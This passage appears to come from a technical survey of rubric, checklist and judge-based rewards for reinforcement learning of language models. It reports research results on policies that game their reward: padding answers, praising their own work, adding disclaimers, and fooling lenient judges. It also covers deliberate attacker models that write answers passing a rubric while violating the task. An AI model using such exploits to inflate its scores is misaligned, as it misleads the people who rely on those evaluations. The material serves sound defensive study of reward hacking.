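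| Source of the preference | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge's single score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklist improved all five results. The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows specific instructions, which is what the checklists were made to measure. Skywork did better on the last two, which test general helpfulness. Its lead on AlpacaEval was large, and it remained ahead, by 41.5 to 37.1, after a correction for length. The title's claim that checklists are better therefore holds for following instructions but not for general preference.

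Skywork was also better than the checklist score at predicting which of two responses people prefer, but the model trained with it followed instructions less well. On the hard chat questions of RewardBench, a test of reward models, Skywork was right 89.9% of the time and the checklist score was right 80.7% of the time.

The judge scored each checklist item 25 times to reduce noise, and grading took 92 hours on eight H100 processors, compared with about 3 hours to train each model. Scoring each item five times cut grading to 40 hours and kept much of the benefit, though the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

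### Comparing stories in pairs

In creative writing, a list of requirements leaves out much of what makes one text better than another. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained a pairwise judge that writes out principles for the task, criticises both texts and then scores each from 0 to 10. To avoid comparing every pair in a group of responses, they picked one at random and compared the others with it. Each of the others received an advantage of +1 if it beat the chosen response and −1 if it didn't. They discarded the group if nearly every response won or nearly every one lost, since the judge might have overrated or underrated some superficial feature of the chosen response.

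The researchers compared this method with GRPO on a conventional scalar reward model, starting both runs from Qwen3-32B-Base. Responses had a mean length of 1,872 after scalar training and 1,292 after training with the pairwise judge. The explanations in which the policy justified its own work averaged 417 and 58, respectively. Although some of its output turned into gibberish, the scalar-trained policy scored higher than the pairwise-trained policy (8.87 versus 8.29) on WritingBench, a public benchmark that a language model grades. It scored lower (2.83 versus 3.84) on the researchers' own test set, which was graded by a separate reward model that agreed well with human raters.

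The scalar reward model had predicted human choices better, with 64.7% accuracy on creative writing against 57.5% for the pairwise judge. As with Skywork, accuracy on existing pairs did not predict which evaluator would train the better policy.

These results don't isolate the effect of comparing in pairs, because the pairwise judge also reasoned before scoring and the two runs used different training algorithms. When both runs started from a model already fine-tuned for writing, human raters preferred the pairwise-trained version in 28 of 166 cases, preferred the scalar-trained version in 18 and saw no difference in 120. This is weak evidence, since chance could easily produce a split of 28 to 18. The reduction in self-explanation is more convincing because it is large and concerns a known exploit.

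### Making part of the task checkable

Most open-ended tasks have some requirements that are easier to verify than overall quality, such as a word limit for a story or a set opening phrase for a letter. Checking these separately gives the policy fewer ways to raise its score. For instance, if a reward model gives long stories higher scores, a policy can gain by exceeding the word limit unless a separate check penalises it. If a program can do the checking, persuasive writing won't affect the result.

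Liao and colleagues tested such a combination. A reward model scored the quality of the writing, and a second model listed the constraints in the prompt and checked whether the response met all of them. The checker was a language model, so it could make mistakes, but each check was narrower than judging whether the writing was good.

Their method, RLMR, does not simply average the two scores. It subtracts a penalty from every response that breaks a constraint, large enough to put that response below the group's average. For $n$ responses, of which $k$ break a constraint, the penalty must be at least

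$$\delta = \frac{n\,(r_{\max}^{\text{vio}} + \gamma) - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

where $r_{\max}^{\text{vio}}$ is the highest score among the rule-breaking responses and $\gamma$ is the required distance below the average. Suppose three stories score 9, 8 and 2, the second exceeds the word limit, and $\gamma$ is 1. The penalty is $(3 \times 9 - 19)/2 = 4$. The second story's score falls to 4 and the group's average to 5, so training now makes stories like it less likely, however well written they are. If every response breaks a constraint, the formula has no solution, and the method discards the group.

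The results for Qwen2.5-32B show what each part contributes:

| Training reward | Writing quality (WritingBench) | Instructions followed (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.14 | 83.36% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 80.41% |
| Constraint checks only | 5.73 | 82.77% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 84.04% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 86.65% |

With the writing score alone, responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average and followed instructions less well, while the checks alone made the writing worse. Both combinations improved both measures. RLMR also discarded groups whose scores offered little to learn from, and without that step its writing score was 7.34. Much of its lead over simple averaging may come from this filtering rather than the penalty.

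Checks can be exploited too. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, rewarded texts for reaching a target length but noted that a policy can easily do this with nearly identical paragraphs, so they added a penalty for repetition. They then averaged the advantages for length, writing quality and format, which lets a strong result on one make up for a weak result on another. Wei and colleagues made it harder to make up for the wrong structure. In their system, a response gains 2 points for winning a comparison and loses 2 for losing, but it loses 5 points if it uses an outline for a short text or omits one from a long text. A response with the wrong structure therefore scores −3 even if it wins, lower than the −2 for a well-structured response that loses.

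More checks do not always help. In the checklist experiments, adding programs to the judge raised the FollowBench score from 73.8 to 75.3 for the model that had already learned to follow instructions, but lowered it from 55.3 to 51.7 for the untuned base model.

### A judge that solves the problem first

If checking part of an answer helps, working out the whole answer before grading might help a judge more. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on school maths problems, measuring accuracy with an answer key hidden from both policy and judge. A 4-billion-parameter model produced answers, judged them itself and trained on its own verdicts. Zhou limited how much it could reason before answering, to keep its accuracy low. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Wang found much the same pattern with judges of school maths.

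Other judges accepted many of the same errors. A panel of three models from different companies, which passed an answer only if all three agreed, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Training against the panel made the problem worse. Telling the judge to recompute the answer hardly helped either, as the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. The same judge accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, even though the policy's answer was visible throughout.

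A judge with its own answer can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake. If it reaches its answer independently, its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. Zhou also used this kind of judge to provide the training reward, having it solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer. In a replication with a policy from Google's Gemma family, the judge's false-positive rate stayed near 0.5%. With the ordinary judge, three of five Gemma runs had shown reward hacking. The safer reward prevented the hacking but did not make the original policy noticeably more accurate at maths.

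This remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem and tell whether two answers match, and open-ended tasks don't meet these conditions. A judge could write its own reply to the parent of the feverish baby, but requiring the policy's reply to match it would reject almost every good reply. If the judge instead decides whether the policy's reply is about as good as its own, it goes back to grading text by how convincing it seems, and it also favors replies like its own.

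Parts of an open-ended answer can still meet both conditions. For example, one medical question in *Rubrics as Rewards* includes a calculation, $40 \times 65 \times 0.3 = 780$, which a judge could do before reading the response. The judge could not decide beforehand whether the response explains well why a doctor should give only part of that dose at first. Zhou suggests that committing to a rubric in advance might extend the idea to open-ended work, but does not test this. The rubric would fix what the judge looks for, but the judge would still have to decide from the policy's own text whether each criterion was met.

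### Preferences or rubrics

The case for preference models is that people can often recognise better writing without being able to say what makes it better. Comparisons record that judgement, while a rubric leaves out whatever its writer fails to put into words. Wei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on about 49,000 comparisons, which raised its agreement rate on LitBench, a benchmark of paired stories, from 68.8% to 80.7%. Preference data can therefore be used to train a pairwise judge, even without a scalar reward model.

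The case for rubrics is that developers can see what they reward. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that hacking often arises because the reward is "too compressed", with many goals squeezed into one number. A rubric's verdicts are also combined into one number, a weighted sum, before GRPO uses them, so the policy can still exploit the reward, as the runs in *Rubric Dropout* show. But developers can still inspect the separate verdicts. When Viswanathan and colleagues noticed policies writing overviews, they added one requirement to every checklist, that the response address the request directly. Correcting a reward model would have meant collecting new comparisons and retraining it.

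The two approaches suit different tasks. *EvoRS* (2026) likewise matches single scores to broad quality and pairwise comparison to subtle differences in writing or role-play. None of the experiments above trained the same policy on all four kinds of score, so the table suggests starting points and does not rank the four.

| Situation | Score to try first | Exploit to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt sets a length, format or wording | Program checks, plus another score for quality | Repetition or filler that passes the check |
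| Experts can list what a good answer needs, as in medicine | A rubric for each prompt, written from a reference answer if there is one | Padding, and neglect of anything unlisted |
| Quality is mostly a matter of taste, as in fiction | A pairwise judge trained on human preferences | Longer or showier text that wins comparisons |
| Many comparisons are available but grading must be cheap | A reward model, with a short training run | Growing length and self-explanation |
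| Neither comparisons nor criteria exist yet | A judge's single score, as a baseline | Fluent answers with mistakes in them |
| Part of the answer has an exact solution | A judge that solves that part first | Errors that the judge makes too |

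## Writing criteria that are hard to game

If a rubric omits some part of quality or gives it little weight, a policy can exploit that gap even when the judge applies every criterion correctly. A better judge reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because the flaw is in the rubric.

### Judging with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues showed this in a medical run with a strong training judge, which agreed with their panel of frontier models on about 92% of criteria. The panel compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the starting model on 78.4%. For the comparison without the rubric, they also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

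| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points and every other score fell, while the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Part of the gap may be due to the panel's instructions, which were to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but a different prompt might have led to less severe scores.

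Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. Presence criteria give credit for something the response contains, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while absence criteria give credit for avoiding something bad, such as a false statement. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria and found that presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. Over training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can attach to almost any medical answer.

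The researchers call this evidence correlational. For a given prompt, versions of the policy that met more presence criteria wrote longer answers (a correlation of 0.53) and made more false claims (0.20). False claims as a share of all claims showed no such link (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. Nobody trained a second policy on rebalanced rubrics, which would have tested the explanation directly.

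In a repeat on HealthBench prompts, the overall score fell less, from 4.64 to 4.41. HealthBench's rubrics give absence criteria 22.5% of the weight, and the researchers consider the smaller effects consistent with that better balance. But the policy never trained on those rubrics, so their balance cannot explain why judges who did not see them found a smaller decline.

### How much a penalty must weigh

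Mahmoud and colleagues write the reward so that undesirable properties have negative weights:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j\,c_j + \sum_{w_j<0} |w_j|\,(1-c_j)}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if criterion $j$ is true of the response. A response therefore earns the weight of a penalty by avoiding the fault. Suppose a rubric for the feverish baby has four presence criteria and one penalty, and the policy writes one padded reply and one short, accurate reply:

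| Criterion | Weight | Padded reply | Accurate reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to seek emergency care | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks the baby's age | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | Yes | No |
| Describes how to keep the baby comfortable | 2 | Yes | No |
| Makes a false claim | −1 | Yes | No |

With a penalty of −1 for false claims, the total weight is 10. The padded reply earns 9 points for its content and none for avoiding false claims, so it scores 0.9. The accurate reply earns 5 for its content and 1 for avoiding false claims, so it scores 0.6, and training favours the padded reply. If the penalty is −6, the total weight becomes 15. The padded reply then scores 9/15, or 0.60, while the accurate reply earns 6 points for avoiding false claims and scores 11/15, or 0.73.

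The padded reply falls behind once the penalty exceeds 4, the combined weight of the two criteria that only it meets. A penalty must therefore be larger than the extra credit the fault helps a reply earn. The rubrics in the medical run had about 26 criteria per prompt, so padding could earn far more extra credit there than in this example.

Heavy penalties create a different exploit. With the penalty at −6, a reply with no content scores 6/15, or 0.40, because it makes no false claims. A reply that meets the first two criteria but contains one small error scores only 5/15, or 0.33, so the policy can raise its score by saying less. A yes-or-no penalty also deducts the same amount for ten false claims as for one. Each time the judge gets this criterion wrong, the score changes by 0.4.

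### Wording the criteria

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, publish the instructions they gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for writing rubrics. Each criterion should test one thing, be specific enough for a yes or no, and contain the facts that the judge needs. Applied to the fever question, these rules lead to revisions like the following:

| Draft criterion | Revised criterion | What the revision prevents |
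|---|---|---|
| Covers warning signs and how to take a temperature | A separate criterion for each | Full credit for half the content |
| Gives the right temperature threshold for a young baby | States that a baby under three months with a temperature of 38°C or more needs urgent medical care | Credit for any confident number |
| Is well organised | Gives the advice on urgent care before anything else | Credit for a tidy layout alone |

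Judges often accept a compound criterion when the response meets only part of it, so splitting it into separate criteria helps even with a strong judge. The writer should divide the original weight between the parts, because splitting otherwise increases the total weight on presence criteria. The instructions also forbid overlapping criteria, so that a response does not lose points twice for one error. They suggest that a model should fail about half of a rubric's criteria, because GRPO learns nothing from a rubric that every response satisfies.

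Requiring specific criteria can worsen a rubric's bias toward what a response includes, because it is easier to write a specific criterion about what to mention than about what to avoid. Zhang and colleagues criticize "the response must be accurate" as too vague, though they also warn against rubrics in which every criterion begins with "the response mentions". One remedy is to name likely errors, for example by requiring that the reply not recommend adult medicine. *Rubrics as Rewards* uses a prompt that asks for such pitfalls but puts conciseness in the optional category, which has the lowest weight. A response that doubles in length to add one more essential fact therefore scores higher.

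Training on rubrics does not necessarily make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small policy on expert-written criteria for following instructions. The policy's average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while its responses became 33% shorter. The criteria came from a benchmark whose prompts often set limits on length, format and style, so padding could lower the policy's score. The researchers tested the policy on only 81 prompts and used the same prompts to pick its best version.

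Human editing tends to make machine-written criteria stricter. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, compared a human-revised rubric with drafts from three language models on 200 training examples. The revised rubric generally produced lower scores, and the researchers conclude that the editing mainly corrected criteria that were too permissive or underspecified.

### Veto criteria

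A veto cancels the reward when a response shows a particular fault, however good the rest is. Meta's *AdvancedIF* used this approach after the policy began to praise its own answers. It added two criteria to every prompt, requiring the response to be free of odd artifacts such as lengthy self-evaluation and to end with a complete sentence. A response earned 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so failing either new criterion cancelled the reward. *AdvancedIF* reports that the additions fully solved the problem in its experiments, but its evidence is the qualitative observation that the artifacts and overlong answers returned without the two criteria.

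This all-or-nothing reward raised the policy's benchmark score from 51.4% to 58.1%, compared with 53.6% for a fractional reward equal to the share of criteria met. The benchmark counts only responses that meet every criterion, so it favours the all-or-nothing reward. The fractional reward scored higher on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, at 64.4% compared with 56.4%.

An all-or-nothing reward also gives weak policies little to learn from. Suppose a policy meets each of ten criteria 70% of the time, independently. It meets all ten in 2.8% of responses, so about 80% of groups of eight responses contain no success, and every response in those groups gets the same score of zero.

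*CARE* (2026) limits the veto to criteria aimed at known exploits. It multiplies the ordinary rubric score by the verdicts on those criteria:

$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \times \prod_{k} s_k$$

where $s_k$ is 1 if the response passes veto criterion $k$ and 0 if it fails. In the fever example, suppose the false claim becomes a veto and leaves the weighted sum. The padded reply scores 0, the accurate one scores 5/9, or 0.56, and a reply that says nothing also scores 0. Silence no longer pays. But a helpful reply with one trivial error scores 0 as well, and a single false alarm from the judge wipes out a good reply's entire reward. Vetoes therefore suit faults that the judge can recognise reliably and that no good response needs, such as self-praise. Factual errors vary in seriousness and are harder to detect, so a weighted penalty is usually safer for them.

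*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a milder veto for image generators. When a detector finds a known exploit, the method removes any positive preference reward but leaves a negative one unchanged. The model gets no extra reward for avoiding the exploit, so the detector does not become another score to maximise. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prioritises criteria that a program can check, and it handles critical faults, such as repetition or a switch of language, when it combines the scores.

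Zhang and colleagues used a plain weighted average in their experiments but do not consider it the best choice. The alternatives they list include the single overall grade in *Rubrics as Rewards* and the weighted average of 0-to-100 scores that Viswanathan and colleagues used. They also list *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), which lets criteria depend on one another when it combines them, and which *CARE* cites for its use of vetoes. Their last example is the report on Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in which a model critiques responses and weighs the criteria against its own priors. This allows more flexible judgement but makes it harder to see which criterion produced the reward.

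### Contrasting strong responses

A rubric written from the prompt alone usually covers the basics, which strong responses all get right. Zhang and colleagues argue that errors in ranking those strong responses cause most of the damage in training. In their model, training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the probability of a response with score $u$ by $e^{u/\beta}$. If true quality and scores are both spread evenly from 0 to 1, the trained policy's average quality is

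$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of responses that score $u$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response scoring 1 counts about 148 times as much as one scoring 0.5, so mistakes among weak responses hardly matter. When the researchers reversed the ranking of the best responses, the policy's win rate looked acceptable at first and collapsed as the KL divergence grew. When the proxy ranked only the top 10% correctly, the win rate came close to the optimum at moderate divergence. The model assumes that equally good responses always get equal scores, so it does not cover a bias towards length or praise.

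Their method puts this into practice. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric, and a judge scores a pool of responses with it. GPT-4.1 then studies the top two, identifies what distinguishes them, and adds or rewrites criteria accordingly. The cycle repeats with the new top two. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, on the resulting rubrics and compared it with Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size:

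| Rubric | Health win rate | HealthBench score | Finance win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt only | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
| Refined with four strong pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% |
| Refined with four strong pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

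GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so the policy may have learned that model's preferences. The HealthBench gain is better evidence because physicians wrote its criteria. In longer runs, policies trained on the simpler rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. The most refined rubrics delayed the decline until late in training but did not prevent it. They also ranked strong responses poorly, with an accuracy of 47.9%, up from 40.3% for the first drafts. Both figures are below 50% because they count every tie as an error.

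The method tends to add presence criteria, which give an answer points for mentioning something. In one example, two answers to a question about a dangerous infection behind the eye each scored 18 out of 20. Under the refined rubric, they scored 25 and 22 out of 27, because the higher-scoring answer mentioned urgent imaging and further nerves that the infection can affect. Imaging matters a great deal in such an emergency, but adding criteria like these across thousands of prompts would reward longer and longer answers.

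Of the refinements that introduced penalties or prohibitions, 56.5% came from comparing the weaker model's responses and 43.5% from comparing the stronger model's. A developer who compares only excellent answers may miss faults that those answers lack but a policy in training still produces.

### Attacking rubrics before training

Testing a rubric on strong responses shows what it fails to reward, but not which bad responses it would accept. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether rubrics accept bad responses, using 169 tasks that have no honest answer of the kind requested. Each task supplies a few documents and requires a conclusion that they do not support. A certificate, hidden from the model that writes the rubric, lists which claims an honest answer may and may not make.

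In the test, a model writes a rubric from the question and documents. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, grades this answer and a prepared honest one, and then Opus 5 checks the attacker's answer against the certificate. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer breaks the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

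One task required an exact probability that a drug prevents an illness, but the documents reported no prevention trials. The generated rubric gave full marks for a probability of zero, as if the lack of trials showed that the drug doesn't work. The attacker's answer scored 100 and the honest answer scored 36.

The researchers tested rubrics from eleven models. On the main set of 150 tasks, attackers exploited the rubrics on between 8% (Opus 5) and 26% (GPT-5.4-mini) of tasks. On 45 tasks chosen for difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%. Rubrics written directly from the certificates had no exploits on those 45 tasks, so sound rubrics are possible for them. However, the setup partly guarantees this result because the final check uses the same certificates.

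A crude rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers failed on 64% of the hard tasks, and seven of the eleven models did no better. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from specific criteria exactly which unsupported claim to make. The advice to state required content therefore holds only if the content is right, so rubric writers should check that the evidence supports each required claim. Telling the models to reward faithful use of evidence lowered the failure rates of three of them, from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5 and by less for the other two, but did not eliminate the exploits.

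The absolute exploitation rates depend heavily on the model that checks the certificate. For the same 45 rubrics and answers, the rate was 33.3% with Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. The researchers ran a small test without an attacker, in which a model that never saw the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 tasks. On the 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, the rubric always ranked an honest answer first. Selecting the top-ranked of five answers thus did not expose the loopholes that a deliberate attacker found. The researchers did not test whether reinforcement learning would expose them.

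### Repairing what the attacks find

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves a rubric by attacking it. An attacker writes a complete answer that is meant to pass every criterion but fail the task, and states what is wrong with it. If the answer passes, a quality judge that has not seen the rubric checks whether the fault is real and serious. If so, a repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the fault. The system keeps the change only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The loop stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

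For example, a generated rubric for a question about France's capital checked only that the answer named Paris. An answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks, so the revised rubric added a check for that error.

The researchers measured how often each rubric scored the better of two responses higher, across nine test sets:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric written from the prompt only | 70.1% |
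| Attacker describes faults but writes no answers | 71.7% |
| Model writes passing answers without deliberate faults | 72.8% |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 74.0% |
| Full attack and repair | 77.1% |

The second and third rows show that the method needs both parts. A model that criticises a rubric in the abstract may propose repairs that penalise good answers. Answers without deliberate faults reveal little about what the rubric would miss. The gain also depends on which model writes the rubrics. On one benchmark, the gain was more than 11 points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite but less than 1 point for GLM-5.1, whose first drafts were already much better.

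Yang and colleagues then trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 real user requests. Their repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rubrics from *Chasing the Tail* had a slightly higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval (40.0% to 39.6%), but the repaired rubrics had a higher win rate after a correction for length (33.6% to 31.9%). On difficult HealthBench questions, the same policy's communication score rose from 52.7 to 56.3 with the repaired rubrics and fell to 51.2 with those from *Chasing the Tail*. These results are indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because the researchers did not track the training score against a gold judge over a run. The same model was also used as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so it could miss the same fault in all four roles.

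### Faults that nobody listed

Mahmoud and colleagues object to the whole approach because a rubric can list facts that should appear, but no list covers every way an answer can be misleading, bloated or subtly false. A general criterion, such as one forbidding any medically incorrect statement, covers many faults but leaves the judge to find them. In the medical run, the share of such correctness criteria that the policy met rose slightly, from 36.2% to 39.1%, while ratings of factual correctness made without the rubric fell. These criteria carried only 3.6% of the weight, so a larger share might have restrained the policy more, but the judges applying them evidently missed the decline.

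Attack and repair answers the objection better, because a rubric only has to catch the faults that training would reinforce. The loop improved the rubrics without making them much longer. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria grew only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most repairs must have sharpened or replaced existing criteria. The objection still applies to faults that the attacker doesn't find, and even the repaired rubrics misranked nearly a quarter of the test pairs.

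Developers can look for faults in a rubric by having a judge compare a sample of the policy's responses without seeing the rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. When the judge prefers a response that scores lower under the rubric, its reasons may point to a missing criterion. A check before training can cover only what the starting model already does, so some methods add criteria as the policy changes.

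## Choosing and training the judge

A rubric affects training only through the judge that applies it. Developers can test judges on saved answers before a training run, which costs far less than the run. This catches the worst judges, but in several studies, some judges that did well on saved answers led to poor policies when used in training.

### Measuring a candidate judge

Mahmoud and colleagues tested candidate judges on answers that the untrained policy had written to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. They compared each verdict on each criterion with the majority verdict of their panel of frontier models:

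| Judge | Agreement (medical) | False positives (medical) | False negatives (medical) | False positives (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 1.4% | 8.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% |

These errors are shares of all verdicts. The false-positive rates are higher because they count only unmet criteria. The panel found that the starting model failed about 70% of its medical criteria by weight. If the same holds for these answers, GPT-OSS-120B marked about 7% of unmet criteria as met, GPT-4o-mini about 15% and Qwen3-30B-A3B more than half.

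Measuring only agreement with the panel would have missed some of these differences. GPT-5-mini agreed with the panel slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B did, but it made about 50% more false positives. Qwen3-30B-A3B had the fewest false negatives because it accepted far more criteria than the panel did, so a test made up only of good answers would have ranked it first.

Models on a panel can also share the same errors, so the researchers checked the judges against about 3,200 expert verdicts in medicine and about 3,200 in science. GPT-OSS-120B had a macro-F1 score of 80 in both fields, on par with the panel members. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The two judges therefore ranked in the same order against the experts as against the panel, although the experts graded answers from older models, not from the policy.

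The choice of judge made a large difference in training. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same policy once with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which cost much more to run. With the weaker judge, the medical policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. With the stronger judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed near it. Answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weaker judge and 2.8 times under the stronger one. In ratings made without the rubric, overall quality fell under both judges, but more than twice as far under the weaker one.

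### Why false positives matter most

A judge's false positives tend to do more harm than its false negatives, because training tends to move towards answers that the judge overrates and away from those it underrates. If the judge wrongly marks a criterion as met in a bad reply to the parent of the feverish baby, the update makes similar replies more likely, the next groups contain more of them, and the judge repeats its mistake more often. If it wrongly marks a criterion as unmet in a good reply, that reply loses some of its advantage, but the policy can still get the reward with other good replies that the judge recognises, and training moves towards those. False negatives still do some harm. For example, a judge that overlooks brief statements trains the policy to make every point at length.

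Wang's experiments with school maths problems measured this growth. To make the judges comparable, Wang set each one's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers before training. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted from the smaller of the two policies:

| Judge | Before training | Steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% | 86% |
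| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 45% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 43% | 99% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 27% | 89% |

Within each model family, the larger judge resisted reward hacking better. Across all 12 pairings of policy and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less afterward (rank correlation −0.69). However, the starting rate is only a rough guide to the final rate. Three judges that started between 27% and 28% ended between 76% and 89%.

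Wang also repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy then rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the judges caused its earlier failure to improve. The smaller policy did not detectably improve even with the answer key.

Wang's results suggest choosing the more accurate judge for a small policy, even when a weaker judge is already well ahead of it. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the smaller policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one, yet the policy learned to exploit the 3-billion-parameter judge about three times as fast. However, twelve pairings are too few to separate the effect of a judge's own ability from that of its lead over the policy.

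### Three recurring errors

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from their four main runs in which the training judge accepted a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 read the explanations on both sides and described in one sentence why the judge had gone wrong. The descriptions fell into three groups of similar size, shown here with invented examples about the feverish baby:

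| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | Advises offering feeds more often and counting wet nappies | Advice about feeds only |
| Content inferred but not stated | 34.6% | States that a baby under three months with a fever needs urgent care | "Young babies can get ill quickly, so watch her closely" |
| Match on topic only | 29.4% | States that a fever starts at 38°C | A passage on fever that puts the threshold at 39°C |

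The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both. The mix also barely changed between medicine and science or during training. The method may exaggerate the similarity, because GPT-5.4 was instructed to leave the subject matter out of its descriptions, which removes some possible differences between cases.

Splitting compound criteria reduces the first error, but the other two are harder to prevent by rewording the criteria. In the invented examples, both criteria already specify exactly what the reply must say, but the judge doesn't enforce them.

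### How to ask for a verdict

A model can judge more strictly or leniently depending on how the developer asks for a verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied this request in three ways for a small judge (Qwen2.5-3B) and a larger one (GPT-OSS-20B). They checked the judges' verdicts against the majority verdict of three stronger models, then trained two small policies on medical and science questions.

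Grading a whole rubric in one call saves a lot of computation, but it lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The small judge accepted more criteria when it graded them together, especially those near the beginning and middle of the list, though the increase appeared at every position. The larger judge changed much less. Mahmoud and colleagues likewise found that grading criteria one at a time changed their graders' agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points. Using one call per rubric therefore looks reasonable with a strong judge but risky with a small one.

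Training with judges that gave the verdict before the explanation produced the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge explains first, a mistaken explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict. But giving the verdict first also made judges mark more unmet criteria as met, which is a reason for caution in a long training run.

Asking the judge to score each criterion from 0 to 10, rather than answer yes or no, produced a better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in 7 of 8 with the larger judge. The larger judge was less accurate when it gave scores, but its scores produced fewer ties, so GRPO had more differences to learn from. Many of these gains are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

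### Test accuracy and training results

A larger mismatch between accuracy and usefulness appears in the work of Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Most of their judges are probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and estimates the probability that a response meets a criterion, without the model writing anything. The researchers trained the probes on GPT-4o's verdicts. They then used each judge to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions, and GPT-4o graded the results:

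| Judge | Accuracy on saved answers (macro-F1) | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
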